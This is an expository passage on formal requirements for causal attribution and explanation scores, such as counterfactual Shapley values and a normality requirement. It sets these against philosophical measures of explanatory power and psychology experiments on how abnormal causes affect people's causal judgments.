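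If the sprinkler never stops, q is 1 and both scores fall to zero. The rain would still have mattered with the sprinkler off, but the sprinkler is on every baseline day. The guarantee therefore holds only if every combination of the candidates' values has some chance of occurring. Lee and colleagues assume this, but read literally, their assumption also covers the outcome. That would exclude their own example, because the grass in it cannot stay dry in the rain. The proof uses only the part about the candidates.

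The same difficulty arises when a researcher picks the baseline. Li and colleagues score the steps of a program that takes 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The steps get roughly equal credit when the baseline is random behaviour. But if the baseline is a navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door score about zero, because the navigator would have taken them too. Li and colleagues count these zeros in favour of admissibility. However, their formal definition allows any alternative action, and a wrong turn after the door would have reduced the reward's value by delaying it, so these steps are possible causes. The zeros make sense only if "could have made a difference" means a difference from what the navigator would have done.

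### When effects cancel

Even with every combination available, a possible cause can score zero because its effects cancel. Lee and colleagues show this with two equations:

- X<sub>2</sub> = cX<sub>1</sub> + noise;
- Y = aX<sub>1</sub> + bX<sub>2</sub> + noise.

All the noise terms average zero. Suppose X<sub>1</sub> is how much more a runner trains than average, X<sub>2</sub> is her fitness and Y is her result in points. Each unit of training lowers her result by one point through tiredness (a = −1), but it also adds two units of fitness (c = 2), each of which raises her result by one point (b = 1).

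If we replace her training first, her fitness responds, and the result changes by the total effect, a + bc = 1 per unit. If we have already replaced her fitness, it can no longer respond, and only the direct effect remains, which is a = −1 per unit. For a runner with training x<sub>1</sub>, the score is

½[(a + bc)x<sub>1</sub> + ax<sub>1</sub>] = (2a + bc)x<sub>1</sub>/2 = 0.

Suppose a runner has one unit of extra training and two units of fitness. Her fitness scores 1 and her training scores 0, even though the training passes the but-for test, since she would have finished a point lower with average training.

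Scores can also cancel across baselines. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a chain in which X influences M, M influences Y, and all three are at their average of 0.5. The prediction then equals the average prediction, so SHAP has no difference to divide among the variables. Counterfactual Shapley values have the same problem in a linear chain, because the contributions from baselines above the average cancel those from baselines below it. If the contrast is the average, one could reasonably reply that an average cause of an average outcome has nothing to explain. But then the strong form requires too much, since changing X would still change Y.

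Li and colleagues nevertheless claim the strong form for the plain scores. They argue in their proof that if a possible cause makes a non-zero contribution to some group, and every contribution has a positive weight, the weighted sum cannot be zero. That would follow if all the contributions had the same sign, but the runner's training contributes 1 in one order and −1 in the other, so the two can cancel.

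### Reporting the variance

Lee and colleagues fix this problem by reporting both the average and the variance of each factor's effects. If both are zero, every effect with any chance of occurring must be zero, so no possible cause is left at (0, 0). This works only if we take the variance over the individual effects, before averaging over units and baselines. Their proof depends on this, but their formula doesn't make it clear.

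For the runner with one unit of extra training, the effect is (1 − x<sub>1</sub>′) in one order and −(1 − x<sub>1</sub>′) in the other, where x<sub>1</sub>′ is the baseline runner's training. If training has a variance of 1 in the population, the effects average 0 and have a variance of 2. The pair (0, 2) shows that training mattered, because the variance is not zero.

A reader who sees (0, 2) can't tell that training helped through fitness and hurt through tiredness. The variance has no sign, it is measured in points squared, and the variances do not add up to anything that needs explaining. For the forest fire, the variance is also redundant. Each effect of lightning is either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.705 already fixes the variance at 0.705 × 0.295, or about 0.21. Reporting the average positive effect and the average negative effect separately would also satisfy the strong form, and would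 be easier to read.

Li and colleagues combine the two numbers into one for a different purpose, choosing which past attempts a program should practise on again. They use the square root of the average squared score, which stays above zero even when helpful and harmful effects cancel out. The same calculation on the runner's individual effects gives √2, or about 1.4. This single number satisfies the strong form, but we can't tell from it whether training helped.

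### Is the weak form proved?

The weak form is based on the idea that exact cancellation is a coincidence. In the runner's model, the score is zero only when 2a + bc = 0. The values of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. If we drew a, b and c at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting a point on this surface would be zero.

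Lee and colleagues generalise this by treating all the effects of a factor as real numbers that can vary freely. But when the outcome is yes or no, as in most of their examples, every effect is −1, 0 or 1. The effects then can't vary by small amounts, so the argument about volume does not apply.

In an invented case, the outcome is whether a plant lives or dies. In watered soil, every plant lives. In dry soil, half of the plants live only if they get fertiliser, and the other half live only if they don't, because it burns their roots. One plant got both water and fertiliser and lived. Replacing the fertiliser before the water makes no difference. After we take away the water, the fertiliser saves plants of the first kind and kills plants of the second. We don't know which kind this plant is, so the effects cancel and the fertiliser scores zero, although it is a possible cause whichever kind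 the plant is.

If 60% of plants were of the first kind, and water and fertiliser were each independently present half the time, the fertiliser would score 0.2 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.025. The coincidence here is in the probabilities, so a proof for yes-or-no outcomes should keep the equations fixed and vary the probabilities of the units. The score multiplied by the probability of the evidence is a polynomial in those probabilities. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume.

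We still have to rule out a polynomial that is zero everywhere. When no candidate influences another, we can use a smallest set of changes to the other candidates that lets X matter. If a baseline differs from the actual case in exactly those factors and X, then X has an effect only in the orders where all the other changes come before the change to X, so nothing can cancel it. When candidates do influence one another, the polynomial can be zero everywhere. The runner's two effects cancel in every baseline, whatever the probabilities, so only a change in a, b or c would give her a nonzero result.

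Even a complete proof would be of limited use. "Almost all models" presupposes a way of drawing models at random, but a person with a question usually has one model. People also write rules with round numbers, such as minus one point or plus two, which makes exact cancellation more likely. Near-cancellation is a problem too. If a were −0.99, the training would score 0.01 per unit, which satisfies the requirement, but anyone estimating that score from data would probably report it as zero.

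### Making an event less surprising

Philosophers usually mean something else by explanatory power, and they measure it by degree. Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, start from the idea that a powerful explanation makes an event less surprising. For an explanation h and an event e, their measure is

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)].

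Schupbach and Sprenger's measure of explanatory power runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the hypothesis h makes the event e more probable. In the fire model, with nothing else known, lightning scores 0.90 and dryness 0.04. But shark attacks score the maximum of 1 as an explanation of ice-cream profits, because they are high in exactly the months when profits are. Schupbach and Sprenger would not accept this as an explanation. Their formula assumes that a hypothesis explains the event and measures only how strongly, so some other test has to rule out shark attacks first.

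The measure can also give a possible cause zero explanatory power. If we already know that the sprinkler was on, wet grass is no surprise, so learning that it rained cannot make it less surprising.

### Going further back

In *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, Kinney (2023) combines prediction with a second virtue, tracing an event's causes further back. His example comes from Benjamin Eva and Reuben Stern. Ettie asks her father why their football team lost, and he replies that they were fifty points down when the fourth quarter started. This makes the defeat almost certain but hardly tells her anything. She is satisfied only when she hears that the best player was injured in the opening minutes.

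Kinney looks for a measure that depends on three quantities: the probability of the event after an intervention that brings about the cause, its probability without that intervention, and the proximity of cause to event. To find the proximity, he counts the arrows on the shortest path between them and rescales, so that the longest such distance in the model gives 0. Using interventions means that shark attacks score zero. If a cause raises the probability of the event, a more distant cause should score higher, provided the probabilities are the same. Kinney proves that only one family of formulas satisfies his full list of conditions. One formula that meets the conditions just described is

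[P(e | do(c)) − P(e)] / [P(e | do(c)) + P(e) + α × proximity],

where α is a positive number that sets how much depth matters.

Suppose the team loses half its games, 99% of those in which it is fifty points down, and 80% of those in which its best player is injured early, and that interventions would give the same percentages. The injury leads to the deficit, which leads to the defeat, so the injury has a proximity of 0 and the deficit 0.5. With α = 1, the deficit scores higher, at 0.25 to the injury's 0.23. With α = 2, the injury scores higher, at 0.23 to the deficit's 0.20. The two virtues favor different causes, so someone has to choose how to weigh them. The zero-or-not requirement avoids this choice because it is met as long as both the deficit and the injury get some credit.

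### Explaining what someone does not yet know

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation by what a person knows. As Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2003) put it in *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, an explanation is a fact that the person isn't sure of but that, if true, would be a cause of the event whatever else turned out to be the case. More exactly, take all the cases that the person considers possible. X = x explains the event if:

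- the event occurs in all of these cases;
- wherever X = x holds, it is a cause of the event;
- no smaller part of X = x would do;
- X = x holds in some of the cases but not in all of them.

In one example, two arsonists may each have dropped a match in a dry forest, and either match would have burned it down. Someone who knows only that at least one of them meant to start a fire can explain the blaze by the first arsonist's match. Under the 2005 definition of a cause, his match is a cause whenever he dropped it, even if the other arsonist dropped one too. Someone who already knows he dropped it learns nothing from being told, so for that person it is not an explanation.

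Often a fact would be a cause in only some of the cases where it holds. Halpern and Pearl then call it a partial explanation, and its explanatory power is the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. For example, a person may know that the forest was dry and burned, but not whether lightning struck. If it did strike, there is a 95% chance that no other source of fire was present, so lightning has a power of 0.95. But this number depends on the model. If we treat the other source as a variable we can set instead of a background factor, lightning is also a cause in the remaining 5% of cases, and its power rises to 1.

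Of the measures so far, this one is closest to the zero-or-not requirement. If a single factor has any power as a partial explanation, it is a possible cause, provided the other variables in the test are also candidates. But a possible cause can have no power. In the bank model, Alice's bad credit is not a cause of her refusal even under the 2005 definition, so it has no power to explain the refusal, whereas the strong form requires it to have a nonzero score. Facts the person already knows also lose their power under this measure, although they keep their scores under the strong form.

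### Answering more what-if questions

In a pair of papers on explanatory generalisations, Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward (2003) judge an explanation by the range of what-if questions it can answer, but they don't give it a single numerical score. One explanation is clearly deeper than another if it gets the outcome right for every change that the other handles and for some further changes. For instance, the van der Waals equation still describes how gases behave at pressures where the simpler ideal gas law fails, so it can support a deeper explanation.

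If we know whether the grass would have been wet under every combination of rain and sprinkler, we can answer four what-if questions. We can answer fewer from the two scores of 0.2, which don't even show whether rain and the sprinkler could each wet the grass alone or only together. A non-zero score that meets both requirements means that the answer to at least one what-if question about the factor is that the outcome would have changed. The zero-or-not requirement captures only this much of Hitchcock and Woodward's idea. It captures even less of the other measures, because it does not involve surprise, depth or what the listener knows.

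### What people count as explaining more

Psychologists have tested several features that might make one explanation more satisfying than another. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, Tania Lombrozo (2007) told participants about an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that each caused one. When nothing else distinguished the explanations, participants preferred the single disease.

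In further experiments, Lombrozo told participants how common the diseases were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the single disease affects one alien in a hundred, while each of the other two independently affects one in five. Having both is then four times as likely as having the single disease. Participants needed disproportionate evidence of this kind before they gave up the simpler explanation, but they did give it up when the information clearly favoured two diseases.

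Lombrozo's participants were choosing between rival guesses about which diseases the alien had, whereas Lee and colleagues assume that the explainer already knows what happened and has to assign credit for it. So this result isn't evidence against explanatory power, under which we can never drop a minor cause. A doctor can prefer a single diagnosis for two symptoms and still think, once tests confirm two diseases, that she should mention both.

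An explanation's breadth is the number of facts it covers. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall (1993) described a woman who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Participants rated pregnancy, which accounts for all three, above explanations that account for only one. But Sangeet Khemlani, Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer (2011) found that the preference reverses when nobody knows whether the extra effects occurred. When a doctor has seen one symptom but hasn't been able to check for another, people tend to prefer a disease that causes only the first symptom over one that causes both, even when the two diseases are equally common. So people value covering facts they know about, rather than breadth as such. The zero-or-not requirement can't reflect either preference, because a why-query has only one event to explain.

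Stability is closer to Hitchcock and Woodward's concern. Suppose a plant raises an animal's risk of illness from 20% to 60%, whatever water the animal drinks. A second plant raises the risk from 0% to 80% in animals that drink salty water, and leaves it at 40% in those that drink fresh water. If half of the animals drink each kind, both plants raise the risk by 40 points on average. In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (2018), Nadya Vasilyeva, Thomas Blanchard and Lombrozo compared people's judgments about relationships that differed in this way. People were more willing to endorse causal and explanatory claims about the stable relationship, even though the average strength was the same. A later experiment provided evidence that people also see stable relationships as better guides to action.

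If an animal ate the second plant, drank salty water and fell ill, the plant gets a high score and the strong form is satisfied. The score would be the same if the plant were just as dangerous with fresh water, as long as the evidence includes what the animal drank, the water is not itself a candidate, and the plant is equally common in both models. A reader deciding whether to keep other animals away from the plant also needs to know about the water.

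## Experiments on how abnormality affects the choice of a cause

A train comes off the rails. It would have stayed on them if it had been going more slowly or carrying a lighter load, or if one of the rails had not been bent. In *Causation in the Law* (first published 1959), the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that we choose among such conditions by comparing the accident with the normal case. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) uses the train to illustrate their view. If trains normally travel at that speed with that load without crashing, people will name the bent rail as the cause and treat the speed and the load as background.

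The normality requirement is based on this observation, and says that a more abnormal cause should score further from zero. In experiments since the 1980s, people have often favoured abnormal causes, but the strength and even the direction of this preference depend on how the causes combine.

### Undoing an accident

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied the effect of abnormality indirectly, by asking people to imagine how an accident could have been avoided. In their 1982 study, participants read that Mr Jones had died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck through a red light and into his car. In one version, he had left work at the usual time but taken the shore road to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. Participants then completed a sentence that began "If only". More than 80% of the answers that mentioned the time or the route changed whichever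 was unusual back to normal.

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm theory*, built a general account on such results. They proposed that an event brings alternatives to mind, some remembered and some constructed on the spot, and that we judge how normal the event is by comparing it with these alternatives. They call a feature mutable if people can easily imagine it otherwise.

People tend to find it easier to imagine rare features being different, but rarity is not the only factor. In one experiment, participants had to change the result of a card game by altering a single card. Most improved the losing hand rather than spoiling the winning one, although strong hands are rarer. In another, participants saw a weightlifter whose body weight and best lift did not fit the trend. Of those who corrected only one of the two numbers, 86% changed the lift, which is the effect, rather than the body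 weight, which is the cause.

People can imagine that an accident would have been avoided if some detail had been different, without thinking that the detail caused it. Mr Jones's choice of route made his death easy to undo in this way, but most people would presumably still say that the teenager caused it. Kahneman and Miller suggest that imagining such alternatives can still do harm. Stories about violence often direct attention to the victim, which makes it easy to imagine the victim acting differently, and people may then hold the victim responsible.

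### The quotation behind the requirement

Lee and colleagues support the normality requirement with a quotation that joins two passages about four pages apart in *Norm theory*. The first half, "the affective response to an event is enhanced if its causes are abnormal", is about emotion.

Some of the evidence is about emotion. Two men reach the airport half an hour late and miss their flights. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of 138 people, 96% thought the second man would be more upset. In another example, a hitch-hiker robs Mr Jones, who almost never gives lifts, and another robs Mr Smith, who often does. Most people (88%) expected Mr Jones to feel more regret, but 77% expected others to criticise Mr Smith more. So abnormality can increase regret without increasing blame, and we can't infer from either answer what people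 think caused the robbery.

The effect on regret has replicated well. In *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, Kutscher and Feldman (2018) repeated three of the classic experiments in two preregistered studies with 684 people in total. They again found stronger regret after exceptional than routine behaviour. But this replication does not directly support claims about how people choose causes.

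The second half of the quotation is about causes: "A cause must be an event that could easily have been otherwise." However, Kahneman and Miller add that a cause need not be statistically unusual. It only has to differ from the default, which is the value people assume unless they hear otherwise. For example, people explain odd driving by saying that the driver is young, elderly or female. None of these is rare, but the default driver seems to be a middle-aged man. Differing from the default is a requirement that causes must meet, and it does not imply that a rarer cause deserves a higher score.

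Another passage in *Norm theory*, on victims, comes closer to the requirement. Kahneman and Miller propose that when two features are equally potent, people see the one with more easily imagined alternatives as more causally effective. They did not test this claim there, but Hilton reports some later support from Gary Wells and Igor Gavanski, who found that the conditions people are most likely to mentally undo are also the ones they are most likely to judge as causes.

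### What people already know about the normal case

In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) turned Hart and Honoré's idea into a psychological model and tested it in two experiments. Suppose Ralph trips over Linda while they are dancing. Almost everyone else trips over Linda too, Ralph trips over almost all his other partners, and he has almost always tripped over Linda in the past. Now suppose Sally buys something on a visit to a supermarket. Almost everyone else buys something there, Sally buys something in almost every other supermarket, and she has almost always bought something in this one.

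The two descriptions have exactly the same pattern, but participants said that there was something special about Ralph and about Linda, and nothing special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion. Neither description mentions what other people do with other partners or in other supermarkets, and Hilton thinks that participants filled this gap from their own knowledge. People sometimes trip over each other when dancing, but far from always, so Ralph and Linda must both be unusually clumsy. Most shoppers buy something, so Sally is like everyone else.

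This is good evidence that people compare an event with what they consider normal. It is weaker evidence for the requirement, because the participants had to work out which factors mattered, whereas an attribution scores factors whose effects are already in the model. Dancing and shopping also differ in many other ways.

Cheng and Novick (1991) offer a different account of why people call some factors causes and others mere conditions. They propose that people have a set of events in mind and look for factors that vary with the effect within that set. Oxygen is present whether or not a forest burns, so it can't explain why some forests burn and others don't.

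The same reasoning favours lightning over dryness, because in the fire model lightning raises the probability of a fire far more than dryness does. People could therefore prefer lightning without preferring rare causes as such. To detect such a preference, an experimenter has to change how normal one cause is and keep the other causes the same.

### The professor and the pens

In *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, Knobe and Fraser (2008) gave participants a story about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than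 that the assistant had.

Both groups typically took pens, so a difference in frequency does not explain this result. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews several follow-ups. When professors were also allowed to take pens, participants were less inclined to say that the professor had caused the problem. In another version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors were not allowed to but always did. Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause, even though it was the assistant who had acted unusually. In a study about abortion and euthanasia, people with opposite moral views gave opposite causal judgments.

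Psychologists therefore distinguish several kinds of norm. A sunny winter in Oregon breaks a statistical norm, because winters there are usually cloudy. The professor breaks a prescriptive norm, a rule about what people ought to do. There are also norms of proper functioning, which apply even to objects that nobody would blame. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery. When both wires touched it, people tended to say the red wire had caused the short circuit.

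Icard and colleagues suggest treating all of these as a single notion of normality, because they seem to affect causal judgments in the same way. They leave open how rarity and wrongness combine. This matters in the version where only professors take pens, because a score based only on frequency would favour the assistant as the cause.

### How one person's wrongdoing affects another's rating

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it in a place they knew the child could reach, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller could not count as the cause of the injury because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

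Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason like this in *Causal superseding* (2015). In their first experiment, 60 people read about Bill and Sue, who each obtain one of a pair of bookends. Sue buys hers from an antique shop, and Bill either buys his from a friend or steals it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each person had caused the two of them to own the pair. Bill's theft raised his average rating from 4.80 to 5.97 and lowered Sue's from 4.40 to 3.37, although she did the same thing in both versions.

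One possible reason is that people want to excuse the innocent. Participants thought that owning the pair was a worse outcome when Bill had stolen his bookend, so they may have been protecting Sue from sharing responsibility for it.

The second experiment tests this explanation. Billy and Suzy both log in to a central computer at nine o'clock, and this unexpectedly deletes some emails. In half of the stories, the rules forbid Billy to log in at that time. The deleted emails contain either dangerous viruses, which makes the outcome good, or important customer information, which makes it bad. Among 120 participants, Suzy's average rating was 4.12 when Billy kept to the rules and 2.13 when he broke them. Even when the outcome was good and she had nothing to be excused for, her rating fell from 4.27 to 2.90.

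Billy's rating rose from 3.97 to 5.98 when he broke the rule. About half of the gap that opened between their ratings came from this rise, and half from the fall in Suzy's rating. An experiment that only asks people to choose "the" cause could not separate these two effects.

Kominsky and colleagues discuss a study by Ann McGill and Ann Tenbrunsel (2000), who varied how easily people could imagine one factor having been different and how likely that factor was to bring about the outcome. When the factor was likely to bring about the outcome, making it easier to imagine differently lowered the other factor's rating, as in the story about the emails, but when it was unlikely to, the same change raised the other factor's rating.

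### When either cause is enough

In all of the cases so far, the outcome required two causes together. The receptionist would still have had a pen if only one person had taken one, and the emails would have survived if only one person had logged in. In their third experiment, Kominsky and colleagues varied whether both causes were needed. Billy and Suzy arrive at the office at nine and set off a motion detector. In some stories the detector goes off only if two people are in the room, and in others one person is enough. The stories also vary in whether Billy was supposed to be there.

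The fourth experiment replaced the office rule with chance. Alex rolled two dice and flipped a coin at the same time, and won. Depending on the version, he needed both heads and a high enough total on the dice, or just one of them. A high enough total meant either one above 2, which is almost certain (35 chances in 36), or one above 11, which is very unlikely (1 in 36). Participants rated to what extent Alex won because of the coin flip, which always had a probability of one half.

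In both of these experiments, participants rated the factor that stayed the same. Icard and colleagues used similar stories but asked about the factor that changed. They recruited 480 people for an experiment on prescriptive norms and another 480 for one on statistical norms. Each experiment used four stories. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Factor that people rated | Both needed: norm kept | Both needed: norm broken | Either enough: norm kept | Either enough: norm broken |
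|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kominsky and colleagues, motion detector | Suzy, while Billy keeps or breaks a rule | 4.11 | 2.46 | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Kominsky and colleagues, board game | the coin flip, while the dice total is likely or unlikely | 5.19 | 2.88 | 4.27 | 4.46 |
| Icard and colleagues, prescriptive norms | the person who keeps or breaks the rule | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Icard and colleagues, statistical norms | the likely or unlikely factor itself | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

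When an event requires two factors, people rate one as more of a cause if it is abnormal, and they rate the other as less of one. When either factor alone is enough to produce the event, people rate a factor as less of a cause if it is abnormal, which Icard and colleagues call "abnormal deflation", and their rating of the other factor barely changes.

A simple preference for abnormal causes cannot explain this reversal. It also counts against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation among the factors, since an abnormal factor can be judged less causal without the other factor being judged more causal.

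The reversal is smaller than the more familiar effect. With prescriptive norms, breaking a rule raised ratings by more than one standard deviation when both factors were needed, and lowered them by about half a standard deviation when either alone was enough. With statistical norms, the two effects were closer in size, at roughly 0.6 and 0.4 of a standard deviation.

The samples also have limits. The participants in these experiments were online workers who earned 20 or 25 cents for reading one short story. Icard and colleagues excluded 110 of the 480 people in the experiment on statistical norms, because they had failed questions about the rules or the probabilities in the story. This was a sensible precaution, but it also suggests that many readers don't take in such information without effort. (Kominsky and colleagues analysed 234 people in the third experiment and 107 in the fourth. For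 the third, they report recruiting 240 and excluding nine, which would leave 231.)

The experiments in the table compare only two levels of normality. Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues (2019) instead varied the probabilities of two events in small steps. They replicated the main effects reported by others and found some patterns that existing theories did not describe well. Their results matter for any numerical score, because a rule that correctly predicts the direction of an effect can still be badly wrong about its size.

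Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) replaced stories about people with animations of physical objects. Participants still tended to pick the abnormal event as the cause when the outcome required both events, and the normal event when either was enough. People don't blame physical objects for breaking rules, so moral judgment is unlikely to explain this result.

### Imagining what else could have happened

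*Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) explains the pattern by supposing that people imagine variations on what happened, and imagine normal ones more often than abnormal ones.

Suppose someone is judging whether Billy set off the motion detector. Sometimes she imagines him staying away and checks whether the detector would still have gone off. At other times she imagines him coming in and checks whether this would have been enough to set it off even if other things had gone a little differently. If Billy was not supposed to be there, she will more often imagine him staying away.

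If the detector needs two people, it would not have gone off without Billy, so he always passes the first check. He may fail the second, because Suzy might not have come. Breaking the rule leads people to make the first check, so it raises his rating. If one person is enough, Suzy would have set off the detector without him, so he fails the first check, but he passes the second whatever Suzy does. In this case, breaking the rule lowers his rating.

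Icard and colleagues built a measure of causal strength on this idea to fit the known effects. They then found that it also predicted the fall in ratings when either factor is enough, which nobody had tested. None of the earlier measures they compared made this prediction. The successful prediction is better evidence for the measure than its fit to the known effects, but the experiments did not test whether people imagine a series of random variations. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that people could reach the same ratings by another process.

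The account also predicts that, when both factors are needed, breaking a norm will raise a person's rating more if the other person has also broken one, because a partner who might easily have stayed away makes the second check harder to pass. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues set out to test this kind of interaction in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*. The same four researchers later reported strong evidence for it in much larger samples, with 1,000 people for moral norms and 3,000 for norms of proper functioning.

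Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas also assume that people imagine variations on what happened, but they propose that people judge a factor to be more of a cause the more strongly it correlates with the outcome across those variations. An earlier version of this measure fitted the graded ratings from Morris and colleagues better than other known models did. The evidence therefore gives reasonable support to the idea that people weigh alternatives by how normal they are, but there is less agreement about how people use those alternatives to judge causes.

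### Blame, and what the question means

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people exaggerate the causal role of those they want to blame. In his 1992 study, a man has an accident while speeding home to hide either cocaine from his parents or an anniversary present for them. The accident happens the same way in both versions, but participants were more likely to name him as the main cause when he wanted to hide cocaine.

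A desire to blame does not explain several of the later results, such as why the dice affect judgments about a coin, or why Suzy's rating falls when the outcome is good. The hardest result for it to explain comes from the motion detector that needs only one person, where people see Billy as less of a cause when he breaks the rule. If they were looking for a reason to blame him, they should have seen him as more of a cause.

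Icard and colleagues allow that blame could still be one influence among others. Among their stories in which both people were needed, breaking a rule raised ratings least in the one with a good outcome. They suggest that people may be reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit for something good, which is the sort of bias Alicke has in mind.

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016) suspect that the test question is ambiguous. Participants could take "Did the professor cause the problem?" as a question about what his action contributed or about whether he is accountable. If they take it the second way, their answers should depend on whether he acted intentionally and whether he knew about the rule. Samland and Waldmann reported five experiments in which judgments were sensitive to such mitigating factors, and concluded that norms had affected judgments of accountability rather than judgments of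 causal contribution.

This objection is serious for the story about the pens and for most stories about wrongdoing. It is less persuasive for wires and animated objects, which are not accountable for anything. It is also unclear why people who took the question to be about accountability would find a rule-breaker less accountable just because the detector needed only one person.

Even with statistical norms, what the people in a story know can affect causal judgments. Kirfel and Lagnado point out in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* that earlier researchers had often neglected this. If a colleague always uses the computer at nine, someone who rarely does so can foresee that logging in at nine will overload it, but the colleague has no such warning. In later experiments, published in 2021, Kirfel and Lagnado found that people rated the person who acted unusually as more of a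 cause only when that person had this advantage in knowledge. In stories about people, then, an apparent preference for rare actions may partly be a response to foresight, though this explanation does not apply to the dice and the coin.

The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept that norms influence causal judgments but deny that norms belong in a theory of causation. They argue that people find some alternatives more relevant than others in much of their thinking, so this tendency reveals nothing special about causes. On this view, the professor and the assistant contributed equally to the shortage of pens, and people who say otherwise are reporting which alternative came to mind.

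Blanchard and Schaffer's argument fits the experimental results as well as Icard and colleagues' does, because both explain the results by the alternatives people consider. The two groups disagree about whether a theory of causation should copy what people do. A requirement on explanations can avoid part of this dispute, because someone could agree that both people contributed equally and still think a helpful answer should mention the professor.

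### What listeners infer from a cited cause

Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) studied the same pattern from the listener's side. In their first experiment, participants knew how the causes combined and which one a speaker had cited, and they inferred how normal that cause was. In the second, they knew how normal the cited cause was and inferred how the causes combined. The results were similar for statistical and prescriptive norms.

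For example, suppose Alex says that he won the board game because of his dice roll. A listener who knows that both the roll and the coin flip had to succeed can infer that the roll was unlikely to succeed, while one who knows that either would have been enough can infer that it was likely to. Someone who doesn't know the rules, but knows that the roll was very unlikely to succeed, can guess that Alex needed both.

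So a speaker who cites one cause rather than another can tell listeners something about the whole situation, even without intending to. This only works if speakers and listeners follow the same pattern. If a scoring rule always favours the more abnormal cause, a reader who sees a high score for the unlikely dice roll may conclude that Alex also needed the coin, when the dice alone would have won him the game.

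## Normality as a formal requirement, set against the experiments

In the experiments, people gave an abnormal cause more credit when the outcome needed both of two causes, and less credit when either would have been enough. The normality requirement does not distinguish between these cases. Lee and colleagues state it as a comparison between two models in which a factor affects the outcome in the same way. The factor's score must be higher in the model where alternatives that lower the outcome are more probable.

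Suppose lightning is the only candidate cause of a fire and always starts one. It strikes in 1% of cases in one region and 50% in another. The alternative that would have prevented the fire, "no lightning", has probability 0.99 in the first region and 0.5 in the second. These are also lightning's counterfactual Shapley values, because lightning was certainly necessary in both places. Lightning therefore scores higher where it is rarer, which satisfies the requirement.

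A factor that works against the outcome should get a more negative score the more abnormal it is. If only a hard frost could ruin an orchard's crop, and one does, the frost's score for crop size is −0.9 where such frosts come one spring in ten and −0.5 where they come one spring in two.

### An error in the formal definition

The definition in Lee and colleagues' appendix appears to have the direction wrong. Under it, a factor is a more abnormal cause in model 2 than in model 1 if alternatives that would lower the outcome are at least as probable in model 1, other alternatives are no more probable in model 1, and at least one probability differs. If model 1 is the region with rare lightning and model 2 the region with frequent lightning, "no lightning" has a probability of 0.99 in model 1 and 0.5 in model 2. Lightning is then more abnormal in model 2, where it strikes half the time. To meet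 the requirement, a score would have to be higher in model 2, so the counterfactual Shapley value would fail because it is lower there.

The proof has the same problem. An alternative with a positive effect is less probable in model 2 than in model 1, but the proof's conclusion is that the weight on positive effects has stayed the same or risen. Swapping the two models in the definition's opening line would make the definition agree with the requirement, so this is probably a labelling error.

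The swap does not fix a second problem. The clause about "other alternatives" covers both those that would raise the outcome and those that would leave it unchanged. Suppose a fire needs both lightning and oxygen. Removing the lightning stops the fire if there is oxygen, but makes no difference if there is none. One clause then requires "no lightning" to be at least as probable in the first model as in the second, and the other requires it to be no more probable. Both can hold only if it is equally probable in the two models. Under the definition, lightning could therefore never be more abnormal in one model than in the other, and the requirement would be empty for the kind of case that motivates it.

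The intended version is probably as follows. Take two models that differ only in how probable the values of X are. X must score higher in the first model if:

- alternatives that could lower the outcome are at least as probable there as in the second model;
- alternatives that could raise the outcome are no more probable there;
- at least one of these probabilities differs, for an alternative that would change the outcome in some unit that fits the evidence.

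The last condition mentions the evidence because admissibility sometimes fixes a score at zero. Alice's flu shot made no difference to her illness, so its score should stay at zero even if flu shots become rarer.

Li and colleagues restate the requirement to fix both its direction and the problem with unchanged outcomes. They multiply the probability of each baseline by the sign of the factor's effect, so positive effects count in favour, negative effects count against, and baselines where the factor has no effect don't count. The factor must score higher in the model where these signed probabilities are higher.

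Neither formal definition ensures that everything else stays the same, although Lee and colleagues state this requirement in words. Suppose that in one model lightning strikes in 1% of cases and another source of fire is present in 90%. In a second model, the figures are 50% and 5%. If lightning alone can start a fire, it has the same effect in every unit of both models and is far rarer in the first. Yet its score is lower in the first model, at 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 against 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, because the forest would probably have burned anyway. A fair comparison has to keep the other source equally probable in both models.

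### Lightning and oxygen

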